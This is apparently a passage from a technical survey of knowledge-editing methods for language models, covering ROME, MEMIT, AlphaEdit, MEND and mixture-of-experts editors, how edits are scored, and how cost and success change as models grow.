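# How well knowledge editing works as language models grow: edit success, specificity, generalization and where facts are stored

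## What a knowledge edit is and how it is scored

Knowledge editing means changing a single fact in a trained language model without retraining it. Language models learn many facts from their training text, and some of those facts are wrong or go out of date. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, give the example of a model from 2019 that still ranks Theresa May above Boris Johnson as British prime minister. Retraining a large model to fix one such answer costs far too much, so researchers have built methods that alter a small share of the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), or that change its answers without changing the weights. How well these methods work on larger models depends a good deal on what one counts as a successful edit.

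Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). An edit changes only the object, for example to give (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome). The new fact is deliberately false, so the model is unlikely to have learned it from its training text. If the model answers "Rome" after the edit, the edit caused that answer.

### The parts of a transformer that editors touch

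A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token up through a stack of layers. At layer *l*, two components each add something to the vector *h* of token *i*:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term *a* comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term *m* comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one token at a time. Because both components only add to the vector, it behaves like a running total, called the residual stream, and later layers can use what earlier layers added.

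The MLP contains two matrices. The first, W_fc, together with a nonlinear function, turns the incoming vector into an intermediate vector *k*. The second, W_proj, turns *k* into the output *m*. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat W_proj as a lookup table: *k* is a key that stands for the subject, and *m* is the value that comes back, carrying properties of that subject. (Some papers write W_in and W_out for the same two matrices.)

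The last token of the subject matters more than the other positions in the prompt, because it is the first place where the model can combine the whole name. Attention only reaches backwards, so the vector at "Eiffel" holds no information about the word "Tower" that follows it. In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), Meng and colleagues found that the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token had a strong causal influence on whether the model produced the right object.

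### Four families of editor

Locate-then-edit methods, the best known being ROME and its successor MEMIT, pick the MLP layers thought to hold a fact and compute a change to W_proj there. Hypernetwork editors, such as KE and MEND, train a second network to turn an edit request into a change to the language model's weights. Fine-tuning uses ordinary gradient training on the new fact, sometimes with a limit on how much any weight can change. In-context editing states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, also include methods that store edits in added parameters or in an external memory.

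### What a good edit has to do

Changing the answer to one prompt is the least of it. Papers test four things, under names that vary from group to group.

| Measure | Other names | Prompt after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | efficacy, reliability | The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | Rome |
| Paraphrase generalization | generality | Where would a tourist go to climb the Eiffel Tower? | Rome |
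| Specificity | locality | The Louvre is in the city of | Paris |
| Ripple effects | portability | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy |

Mitchell and colleagues use "edit success" to mean average accuracy across the original prompt and its rewordings, so their figure combines the first two rows.

There is a trade-off between paraphrase generalization and specificity. *ALOE* (2026) calls this an "address problem" because an editing method must select which internal states receive the new fact. If the selection is too narrow, the model answers "Rome" to the training prompt but reverts to "Paris" when someone rewords it. If the selection is too broad, the model also places the Louvre in Rome.

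Ripple effects are the other facts that have to change because the edited one did. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, define them as the set of triples that the model must add, alter or drop to match the world after the edit. The set can be small or very large. In one of their examples, moving Rome to France would change the country of the Colosseum and the language spoken in the city.

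The RippleEdits benchmark has about 5,000 edits and checks facts up to two steps away from each edited fact. If an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, one check would be whether the model infers that the tower is in Italy. Another would chain two facts in what is called a multi-hop question, such as "Which river runs through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands?", which should now give the Tiber. A third would refer to the tower by an alias, "the Iron Lady". RippleEdits also checks that unaffected facts about the same subject survive, such as the fact that Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower. This tests specificity on facts closely related to the edit.

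Counterfactual edits leave some consequences undecided. For example, if an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, nobody can say whether it was still the entrance to the 1889 world's fair in Paris. Cohen and colleagues avoid most of these cases by writing logical rules by hand for a fixed list of relations.

### zsRE and CounterFact

Much of the literature uses two datasets. zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) began as a question-answering dataset, and editing research adopted it in 2021. Each record contains a factual statement, a rewording of it, and one unrelated fact to test specificity. The requested answers are mostly true, so zsRE tests whether an editing method can insert correct information.

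Meng and colleagues built CounterFact because they found zsRE too easy. Each of its 21,919 records specifies a false object to which the model initially assigns a low probability. One record changes the American football player Percy Snow's position from linebacker to goaltender. Each record also includes two rewordings of the prompt, some with an irrelevant sentence in front, and up to ten "neighbourhood" prompts about other subjects that share the old object, such as other linebackers in Snow's case.

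The damage a specificity test detects depends heavily on which unedited facts it checks. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on single facts, specificity fell from 24.2% to 23.2% on zsRE and from 78.1% to 40.4% on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts. The two datasets use different scoring rules, so these numbers are not directly comparable. But Meng and colleagues plausibly suggest that the damage falls mostly on closely related subjects, which zsRE's randomly drawn facts rarely involve.

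CounterFact papers often combine edit success, paraphrase generalization and specificity into one score, their harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low. A version of MEND trained on CounterFact scored 100% on edit success, 97.0% on generalization and 5.5% on specificity, for a combined score of 14.9.

### Three ways to mark an answer

Two papers can run the same edit on the same model and report very different success rates, because they mark the answer differently.

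The most lenient rule, standard for CounterFact, asks only whether the new object has become more probable than the old one:

$$P(\text{Rome} \mid \text{prompt}) > P(\text{Paris} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The score depends only on whether the model gives the false object a higher probability than the true one. Unedited GPT-2 XL already does so in 22.2% of CounterFact cases.

A second rule counts correct tokens under teacher forcing. The evaluator feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether the model's top choice for each next token is right, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows the weakness with an edit that changes the software engineer Watts Humphrey's university from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of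 Technology. Suppose the edit has no effect and, for simplicity, each word is one token. The model's first choice is "Illinois", which is wrong. The evaluator supplies "Massachusetts" anyway, and the model then predicts "Institute", "of" and "Technology" almost automatically, so the failed edit scores three out of four.

This also happens with real data. Liu and colleagues tested the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on zsRE specificity questions where its answer differed from the dataset's. The model still got 37.6% of the dataset's answer tokens right under teacher forcing.

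Under free generation, the model writes an answer until it stops, predicting each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already written. A judge, now usually another language model, then compares the answer with the target. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, argue for this rule because it matches how people use models. They asked one edited model when April Fools' Day ends. The target was "April 1st", but the model wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Earlier evaluations cut the output to the length of the target, so they would have kept only "April 1st" and marked the answer correct.

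A small case with invented numbers shows how far the rules can part. Two different editors each try to move the tower, and the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". After the edits, the next-token probabilities are:

| Next token | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Paris | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| light | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Edit A passes the first rule because 0.20 is greater than 0.15. But when the model writes freely, always choosing the most likely token, it says that the tower is in the city of light, which if anything means Paris. Edit A also fails teacher forcing, because "Rome" is a single token here and was not the top choice. Edit B passes both of the stricter-looking checks on that token, but it can still fail free generation if the model continues with "Rome, the capital of France".

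The gap is large. Yang and colleagues measured 38.5% average success where earlier work had reported about 96%. Researchers have not settled on one rule, and *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) still scores edits by the share of correct top-choice tokens. The lenient rule also makes it hard to compare small and large models, because scores are already close to the maximum. ROME scores 100.0% on GPT-2 XL and 99.9% on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, so an effect of model size could not show up in these scores.

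### Two meanings of "scale"

Papers on editing use "scale" for two largely unrelated quantities, model size and the number of edits made to one model. In the title of Mitchell and colleagues' paper, it means model size, specifically models with more than 10 billion parameters. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), it means many edits made one after another to the same model. There, the model first loses earlier edits gradually and then abruptly stops working.

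The second usage is now more common. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, plots "scaling curves" from one edit to 10,000 while the model, GPT-J, stays the same size. *HoReN* (2026) goes up to 50,000 edits. It also matters whether the edits are made in a batch, as one joint weight update, or in sequence, each on top of the last.

The number of edits can easily outweigh any effect of model size. In the *HoReN* experiments, specificity for AlphaEdit, a later locate-then-edit method, fell from 0.65 after 2,000 edits to 0.03 after 5,000 on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Comparing a small and a large model shows the effect of size only if both received the same number of edits in the same way.

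### Why size might help, and why it might hurt

There are reasonable grounds for expecting larger models to be easier to edit, and also for expecting the reverse.

The optimistic view is that edits to larger models should disturb other facts less, because these models have more room to store facts separately. A network with three dimensions can store three facts as vectors at right angles to one another, so that changing one doesn't affect the other two. If it has to store six, their vectors must overlap, which is called superposition, and changing one fact also affects those it overlaps with. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured this overlap in several model families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, and found that it shrinks as models get larger.

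The pessimistic case is that larger models may store each fact in more places, which would make it harder to edit. A change at one layer would then miss most of the places that hold "Paris", and a reworded prompt might bring the old answer back. Mitchell and colleagues say targeted edits are difficult because what large networks learn is distributed. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports redundancy of this sort among the layers that process the subject's tokens.

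Yet edits to a single layer often work, which the pessimistic case does not easily explain. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) treats this as a paradox and proposes that ROME and MEMIT edits induce excess attention, which suppresses the other routes to the old fact without erasing them. Redundancy alone would not show that editing works less well in larger models, because a fact could be stored in several places in every model without spreading further as models grow. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) still lists where facts are stored, and how they spread across layers, among the field's open problems.

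The two expectations concern different measures, so both could be right. If larger models have more room to store facts, specificity should improve with size. Edits should work on the original prompt but fail on rewordings, or on questions that depend on the edited fact, if larger models spread each fact more widely.

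## How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact, and what changes when the model grows

ROME and MEMIT both treat an edit as a least-squares problem on the MLP's output matrix W_proj (*W* for short). The algebra is the same at every model size, but its inputs take more resources to compute in a larger model, and a deeper model has more layers where the change could go.

### ROME: one fact in one layer

A matrix can store pairs of vectors. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix *K* and the values as the columns of *V*. Then *W* stores the pairs if *WK* comes close to *V*. Meng and colleagues assume that pretraining has already found the *W* with the smallest total squared error, which satisfies

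$$W K K^{T} = V K^{T}$$

Nobody has the full list of keys in a trained model, but ROME needs only the product *C* = *KK*ᵀ, which records how the entries of the keys vary together. Researchers estimate *C* by running Wikipedia text through the model.

To make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, ROME first computes a key for the tower. It runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower" preceded by each of a set of short random prefixes, records the vector that enters *W* at the last subject token, and averages these vectors. Meng and colleagues used 20 prefixes of 5 or 10 tokens. Leaving the prefixes out lowered ROME's combined score from 89.2 to 86.1.

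ROME then finds the value by gradient descent. With all weights frozen, it replaces the MLP's output at that token with a trial vector and adjusts the vector until the model predicts "Rome". A second term in the objective penalizes any change in what the model predicts after "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower. The search runs for at most 20 steps.

With *k* and *v* in hand, ROME looks for a new matrix *W′* that sends *k* exactly to *v* and adds as little error as possible on the old pairs. This is least squares with one equality constraint, and the standard tool is a Lagrangian:

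$$L(W', \Lambda) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W'K - V \rVert^2 - \Lambda^{T}(W'k - v)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *W′* to zero gives

$$W' K K^{T} = V K^{T} + \Lambda k^{T}$$

Subtracting the first equation removes *VK*ᵀ and leaves (*W′* − *W*)*C* = Λ*k*ᵀ. Since *C* is symmetric, this rearranges to

$$W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k)^{T}$$

The vector Λ follows from the constraint. Multiplying both sides by *k* and requiring *W′k* = *v* gives

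$$\Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^{T}k}$$

The numerator is the gap between the value *W* returns now and the value it should return, and the denominator is a single number. The change to *W* is therefore one column multiplied by one row, which is a rank-one matrix and gives ROME its full name, Rank-One Model Editing.

A two-dimensional case is small enough to do by hand. Let *W* and *C* both be the identity matrix, with *k* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0, 2). Then *Wk* = (1, 0), so the gap is (−1, 2). *C*⁻¹*k* is (1, 0) and the denominator is 1, so Λ = (−1, 2) and

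$$W' = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

*W′* maps (1, 0) to (0, 2), as intended. It still maps the key (0, 1), which is at right angles to *k*, to (0, 1). But the output changes for a key that overlaps with *k*. For example, (1, 1) used to map to (1, 1) and now maps to (0, 3).

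The role of *C* shows up when the stored keys change. An identity *C* describes a store whose two keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose the keys are (1, 0) and (1, 1) instead. Then *C* has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the same calculation gives

$$W' = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

This matrix also sends *k* to (0, 2), but it keeps the output for (1, 1) the same as before. The side effect is now a changed output for (0, 1), which isn't a key in this store. *C* therefore shifts side effects towards directions that ordinary text rarely uses. A real model has far more keys than dimensions, so no update can leave the outputs for all the other keys unchanged.

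### MEMIT: many facts across several layers

ROME writes one fact at a time. MEMIT writes a whole batch, and replaces the hard constraint with a second error term. If *K*₀ and *V*₀ hold the old keys and values, and *K*₁ and *V*₁ the new ones, MEMIT minimizes

$$\lVert W'K_0 - V_0 \rVert^2 + \lVert W'K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2$$

Writing *W′* = *W* + Δ, solving, and subtracting the equation for the old pairs leaves

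$$\Delta = R K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{T})^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - W K_1$$

Here *R* contains the gaps for all the new facts, and *C*₀ is a weight λ times the average of *kk*ᵀ over ordinary text.

Because MEMIT minimizes the sum of the old and new errors, its solution is a compromise between them. With the numbers from the hand-worked case and *C*₀ equal to the identity, it sends *k* to (½, 1), halfway between the old value (1, 0) and the target (0, 2). A larger λ would keep the result closer to the old value. In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) varied λ while making batches of 1,024 edits to Llama-3-8B. Raising λ from 50,000 to 1,000,000 increased specificity from 73.2% to 87.6% but cut edit success from 97.7% to 33.2%. λ needs tuning for each model, and in the MEMIT paper Meng and colleagues used 15,000 for GPT-J and 20,000 for the 20-billion-parameter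 GPT-NeoX.

MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers, on the reasoning that many small weight changes do less harm than one large one. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the vector that the residual stream should hold after layer 8 for the model to give the new answer. Then it works upwards from layer 3. At layer *l*, the update aims to close this share of the remaining gap:

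$$\frac{1}{8 - l + 1}$$

MEMIT assigns a sixth of the gap to layer 3, a fifth of the remainder to layer 4, and so on up to layer 8, which gets all that is left. If every update achieved its target exactly, the six layers would contribute equally. In practice they don't, because a change at layer 3 alters the inputs to every later layer, so MEMIT runs the model again after each layer's update and remeasures the gap.

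Spreading an edit across several layers seems to help. When Meng and colleagues varied which layers they edited in GPT-J, editing more layers improved edit success, paraphrase generalization and specificity all at once. Editing late MLP layers or attention weights worked considerably worse.

### AlphaEdit: keeping the update away from preserved keys

MEMIT will accept some damage to old facts if that helps it fit new ones, and over a long sequence of edits the damage adds up. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, took preservation out of the sum and made it a restriction on which directions an update may use. If Δ*K*₀ = 0, then

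$$(W + \Delta)K_0 = W K_0$$

and every preserved key returns the value it returned before.

To find the permitted directions, AlphaEdit collects keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts as *K*₀ and computes the eigenvectors of *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ. A large eigenvalue means that the preserved keys have large components along that eigenvector. AlphaEdit discards every eigenvector whose eigenvalue exceeds 0.01, stacks the rest as the columns of *Û*, and forms the projection matrix *P* = *ÛÛ*ᵀ. Multiplying an update by *P* removes its components along the discarded directions.

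In two dimensions, suppose the key to preserve is (1, 1). Then *P* has rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½), and it maps the edit key (1, 0) to (½, −½). This is the part of the edit key orthogonal to (1, 1), so an update built on it cannot change the layer's output for (1, 1).

For sequential edits, let *K*ₚ hold the keys of earlier edits, and let *S* = *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ + *K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ cover the new and earlier edits together. The two formulas are then close relatives:

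$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = R K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + S)^{-1}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R K_1^{T} P\,(I + S P)^{-1}$$

*P* depends on the model and the layer but not on the edit, so researchers compute it once and reuse it. After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama-3-8B, Fang and colleagues measured 98.9% edit success on CounterFact with *P*, against 65.7% for MEMIT.

The proof of exact preservation assumes eigenvalues of zero, which real models rarely have. With 100,000 preserved keys and an MLP about 14,000 entries wide, there may be no completely unused direction. The cut-off at 0.01 includes directions in which the sampled keys have small components, so the edit preserves the outputs for those keys nearly but not exactly, and the protection doesn't extend to keys outside the sample.

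Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the original scores for edit success, generalization and specificity. They also found that performance stayed stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, attribute this kind of decline to the fixed projection *P*. *P* protects what the model knew at the start, while a separate penalty protects earlier edits and grows with every batch until it interferes with adding new facts. EvoEdit instead removes each new batch's directions from *P*, so each batch uses up some of a limited number of free directions. A wider MLP could start with more of them, which is one way that model size might help.

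Suresh and Hariharan also tried AlphaEdit on newer model families and found that its advantage varied between them. They attribute this to assumptions built into locate-then-edit methods about how a model arranges its layers and splits a subject into tokens. Phi-3, for example, fuses two of its MLP matrices into one. Moving to a newer model can therefore cause problems unrelated to its size.

### What the key statistics cost

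ROME and MEMIT both need *C* for every layer they edit, and AlphaEdit needs a matrix of the same shape. *C* has one row and one column for each entry of a key, so its size depends on the inner width of the MLP. At the 32-bit precision that the ROME and MEMIT papers use, each number takes four bytes:

| Model | Inner width | Numbers in *C* | Memory per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 6,400 | 41 million | 0.16 GB |
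| Llama-2-7B | 11,008 | 121 million | 0.48 GB |
| GPT-J (6B) | 16,384 | 268 million | 1.07 GB |
| Llama-3-70B | 28,672 | 822 million | 3.29 GB |

From GPT-2 XL to Llama-3-70B, the parameter count rises about 47-fold but *C* grows only 20-fold, because much of the growth goes into extra layers. Llama-2-7B is bigger than GPT-J but has a narrower MLP, so its *C* is less than half the size of GPT-J's. Storing *C* for five layers of the 70B model would take about 16 GB, compared with about 140 GB for the model's weights at two bytes each, so memory for *C* is unlikely to be the main obstacle to editing.

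Computing time grows faster than memory. Inverting a matrix takes time proportional to the cube of its width, so the 70B inversion takes about 90 times as long as GPT-2 XL's and 5 times as long as GPT-J's. In the MEMIT paper, inserting 10,000 facts into GPT-J took 0.9 hours once the target vectors were ready, and the inversion was the slowest part. Finding the 10,000 target vectors took another 6.5 hours. That time depends on the size of the whole model, because every gradient step runs through it, but the work is easy to split across machines.

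Filling *C* used to take the most computation. In *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that the standard procedure passes about 44 million tokens through the model for each edited layer. On one 48 GB graphics card, that took 1.5 hours per layer for GPT-2 XL, 6 for GPT-J and 8 for Llama-2-7B. Across all edited layers, it took about 36 hours for GPT-J and 40 for Llama-2-7B. This is roughly an hour per layer for every billion parameters, so a 70B model would need around 70 hours per layer on similar hardware, if the model fit in memory.

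The ROME and MEMIT papers give a much smaller figure, 100,000 samples. The most likely explanation is that the samples were passages of text, which would average 440 tokens each, though the ROME paper describes them as single key vectors.

Either way, most of that work is unnecessary. *C* is a sum of terms *kk*ᵀ, one per token, and each term can add at most one independent direction. Inverting the matrix in MEMIT's formula therefore requires at least as many independent keys, counting those being edited, as a key has entries, which is 6,400 for GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues found this minimum too low in practice, as edit success for single edits on GPT-2 XL fell from 99.9% to 50.4%. But with twice the minimum, results on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J were nearly identical to those with 44 million tokens. Llama-2-7B needed ten times the minimum under MEMIT because its sampled keys were highly correlated.

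Ten times the minimum is only about 0.25% of the original 44 million tokens for Llama-2-7B. For Llama-3-70B it would be about 290,000 tokens, or 0.65%. Precomputation then takes minutes, so a delay that had grown with model size mostly disappears. Gupta and colleagues did not test long sequences of edits or whether the edited models kept their general abilities, and estimating *C* from so few tokens could plausibly hurt results on both.

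### Choosing the layer in a deeper model

Meng and colleagues chose the layer that ROME edits with causal tracing, which corrupts the subject in a prompt and restores internal states one at a time to see which bring the answer back. In GPT-2 XL they chose layer 18 of 48, counting from 0. For MEMIT they picked the range of layers where blocking the MLPs made the most difference.

The relative depth of the edited layers varies between models. Layer 18 is more than a third of the way up GPT-2 XL, while ROME's default for GPT-J, layer 5 of 28, is less than a fifth of the way up. MEMIT edits layers 6 to 10 of GPT-NeoX's 44. Knowing the right layer for a small model therefore doesn't help much in choosing one for a large model.

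Yoon and colleagues tried every layer of Llama-3-8B instead of tracing. At each layer they made 1,000 edits from CounterFact, each on a fresh copy of the model. Layer 1, the second of 32, had the highest combined score for both ROME and MEMIT, with about 94 for each. They found the same in Llama-2, where earlier work had recommended layer 5.

This is decent evidence that the best layer to edit can be earlier than researchers had assumed. But it comes from single edits scored by the lenient rule, and the best layer for one fact may not be the best for thousands. The models tested had about 7 to 8 billion parameters, so we can only guess whether early layers also work best at 70 billion.

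A sweep like this takes longer on deeper models. It needs a *C* for every layer, and at 8 hours per layer the old procedure would have taken 256 hours on a 32-layer model before the first edit. Computing *C* from smaller samples, as Gupta and colleagues do, removes most of that time. But the same protocol on an 80-layer model would still take 80,000 edits, each slower than on an 8B model, though fewer edits per layer would probably be enough.

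### When a model grows by adding experts

In all the models above, every token passes through the same MLP at a given layer. Many recent models, including GPT-OSS and Qwen3.6, use a mixture of experts instead. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The layer's output is a weighted sum over the experts the router picks:

$$v = \sum_{n} g_n W_n k_n$$

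Here *g*ₙ is the router's weight for expert *n*, which is zero for experts the router did not pick. Developers can add parameters by adding experts, with almost no change in the computation per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for instance, has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token.

This kind of growth makes editing harder. In *MoEEdit*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out that the experts jointly produce each output, so a least-squares solution has to treat all of them together. Each of the 128 experts in a Qwen3-30B-A3B layer has an inner width of 768, which gives a combined width of 98,304. A single *C* for the whole layer would take about 39 GB, nearly twelve times the figure for Llama-3-70B. Editing only one expert takes less memory, but the router may give that expert little weight, or not pick it at all when someone rewords the prompt.

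Editing a mixture-of-experts model also raises a problem that ordinary models don't have. A change at one layer alters the input to the routers above it, which may then send tokens to different experts. This rerouting can impair the model's recall of facts that the edit wasn't meant to change.

To avoid changing the routing, MoEEdit gives each expert its own AlphaEdit-style projection, so that preserved prompts produce the same output as before and the next router receives the same input. To reduce computation, it solves for one expert at a time while holding the others fixed, cycling through them in random order for up to about ten passes. The largest matrix it must invert is therefore only as wide as one expert.

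Gu and colleagues measured routing stability as the share of experts picked before or after editing that were picked both times. After 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B, MoEEdit scored 87% to 90% in the later layers, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 24% to 31%. Without the projection, MoEEdit scored about 73%. Swapping one expert out of eight gives 78%, so the projection reduces the average change from slightly more than one expert per token to less than one.

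Expert-aware editing worked well on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 99.3% edit success and 94.1% paraphrase generalization on CounterFact. On GPT-OSS-20B, which has 32 experts per layer, edit success was 95.9% but generalization was only 44.1%. Plain fine-tuning reached 58.4% generalization on that model but greatly reduced specificity. So expert-aware editing alone does not ensure that an edit generalizes to paraphrases.

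Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, found a way to solve for all experts at once. Stack the keys of all experts, multiplied by their router weights, into one long vector per fact, and let the matrix Ψ hold these vectors for a batch. A standard identity says that

$$\Psi^{T}(\Psi\Psi^{T} + \lambda I)^{-1} = (\Psi^{T}\Psi + \lambda I)^{-1}\Psi^{T}$$

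For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the left side of the identity requires inverting a matrix 98,304 numbers wide, while the right side requires inverting one only as wide as the number of facts in the batch, typically 50. EvoEdit uses the same identity in dense models, so that each edit avoids a computation that grows with the cube of the MLP's width.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, combining the shortcut with a MEMIT-style spread over layers reached only 69.7% paraphrase generalization. Maksimov and colleagues think this is because experts trained together share a lot of structure, which the shortcut ignores by treating them as unrelated blocks. Their editor, MoTE, therefore restricts the update to the main directions along which the experts' weights vary, and generalization rises to 82.6%. MoTE also solves the problem once, at the last edited layer, and reuses the solution for the layers below.

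Once the target vectors were computed, MoTE took 77 seconds to insert 1,000 facts into Qwen3-30B-A3B, and MoEEdit took 477. MoTE's average score was 0.9 to 5.7 points lower in five of six comparisons and slightly higher in the sixth. It loses its speed advantage when a batch holds many more than 1,000 facts, because the matrix it inverts grows with the batch.

Maksimov and colleagues also edited Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer, twice as many as Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both editors took about one and a half times as long on the larger model, and both did worse. MoEEdit's edit success was 93.4%, compared with 97.9% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, and its generalization was 78.6%, compared with 86.5%. The extra experts may not explain the drop, because the two models differ in other ways too. Results also vary between laboratories. Gu and colleagues reported generalization 7.6 points higher than Maksimov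 and colleagues did for MoEEdit on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is about as large as the 7.9-point difference between the two models.

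## How hypernetwork editors work, and how they fare in larger models

ROME and MEMIT calculate each weight change from a formula, while a hypernetwork editor learns from examples how to make the change. Researchers train a second network, the hypernetwork, on thousands of practice edits to turn the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use into a better weight change. This gradient measures how a small change to each weight would affect the loss on the new answer. It is a reasonable start, but fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit, which hurts paraphrase generalization and specificity.

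A trained editor is fast because each edit needs only one forward and one backward pass through the language model. When Meng and colleagues made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the hypernetwork editor MEND took 98 seconds and ROME took 12.3 hours. But each language model needs its own editor, and training one takes a large set of example edits.

### KE: scaling the gradient entry by entry

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, introduced an early editor of this kind, KnowledgeEditor or KE. A small recurrent network reads the prompt, the old answer and the new answer, and further small networks turn its final state into a few vectors. For a weight matrix *W*, these vectors give two matrices *A* and *B* and a number *g* between 0 and 1. The weight change is

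$$\Delta W = g\,(A \odot \nabla_W L + B)$$

where ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. *A* scales each entry of the gradient, *B* adds a correction, and *g* sets the size of the whole change. *A* and *B* are each the product of a column and a row, so KE only has to produce vectors.

Training minimizes the loss on the new answer across several rewordings, while limiting how much the model's predictions for other inputs may change. De Cao and colleagues measured that change by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They argue that limiting changes to the weights instead, as earlier work had done, gives little protection, since a tiny change in the weights can completely change the output for many inputs.

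KE worked well on the models they tried, a BERT fact-checker and a BART question-answering model, both with little more than 100 million parameters.

### MEND: two vectors in place of a matrix

MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), the method in Mitchell and colleagues' paper, exploits a property of the gradient. Suppose a layer computes *v* = *Wu* for one token, and let *δ* be the gradient of the loss with respect to *v*. Raising the weight *W*ᵢⱼ by a small amount raises *v*ᵢ by *u*ⱼ times that amount and leaves the rest of *v* alone, so the gradient for that weight is *δ*ᵢ*u*ⱼ. For the whole matrix,

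$$\nabla_W L = \delta u^{T}$$

For example, if *δ* = (3, −1) and *u* = (1, 2, 0), the gradient has rows (3, 6, 0) and (−1, −2, 0). The two vectors fully determine the matrix. For W_proj, *u* is the key from the account of ROME. When a prompt has several tokens, the gradient is a sum of such products, and MEND handles each product separately.

MEND's network takes *u* and *δ* and returns two new vectors of the same lengths, *ũ* and *δ̃*. The edited matrix is

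$$\tilde{W} = W - \alpha\,\tilde{\delta}\tilde{u}^{T}$$

with a learned step size α for each layer. So MEND, like ROME, makes a rank-one change for each token.

The saving is easiest to see for one large layer. Mitchell and colleagues use a square matrix about 10,000 numbers wide as their example of a large model's layer. Its gradient has 100 million entries, while *u* and *δ* together have 20,000. MEND's network has two layers, and it replaces each of their weight matrices with a product of two thin ones. The last row below assumes that the thin matrices are 1,000 wide:

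| Editor for one 10,000 × 10,000 matrix | Numbers going in | Editor parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map from the full gradient to a rank-one change | 100 million | 2 trillion |
| Two-layer network on *u* and *δ* | 20,000 | 800 million |
| The same network with thin matrices | 20,000 | 80 million |

MEND also shares one editor among all matrices of the same shape, adding only a scale and an offset for each layer. The number of editor parameters therefore grows with the language model's width but hardly at all with its depth. Mitchell and colleagues could train MEND on one graphics card in less than a day, even for a model with over 10 billion parameters.

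Each training step uses an edit, such as changing the answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" to Boris Johnson. It also uses a rewording of the edited question, *x*′ ("Who is the UK PM?"), and an unrelated input, *x*_loc ("What team does Messi play for?"). MEND edits the model, and the training loss then scores the edited model *p̃* against the original *p*:

$$L = -c\,\log \tilde{p}(y' \mid x') + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\|\,\tilde{p}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\big)$$

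The edit term is small if the edited model gives the new answer *y*′ to the rewording. The locality term is small if the model's predictions for the unrelated input have barely changed. Mitchell and colleagues set *c* to 0.1. The loss is backpropagated through the edited language model into the editor, and only the editor's parameters are updated.

The editor starts by returning its inputs unchanged, so its first edits in training are plain gradient steps. When Mitchell and colleagues used an ordinary random start instead, edit success on distilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, fell from 86% to 27%. It fell to 2% when they left out the step that puts the inputs on a common scale.

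### MEND's results by model size

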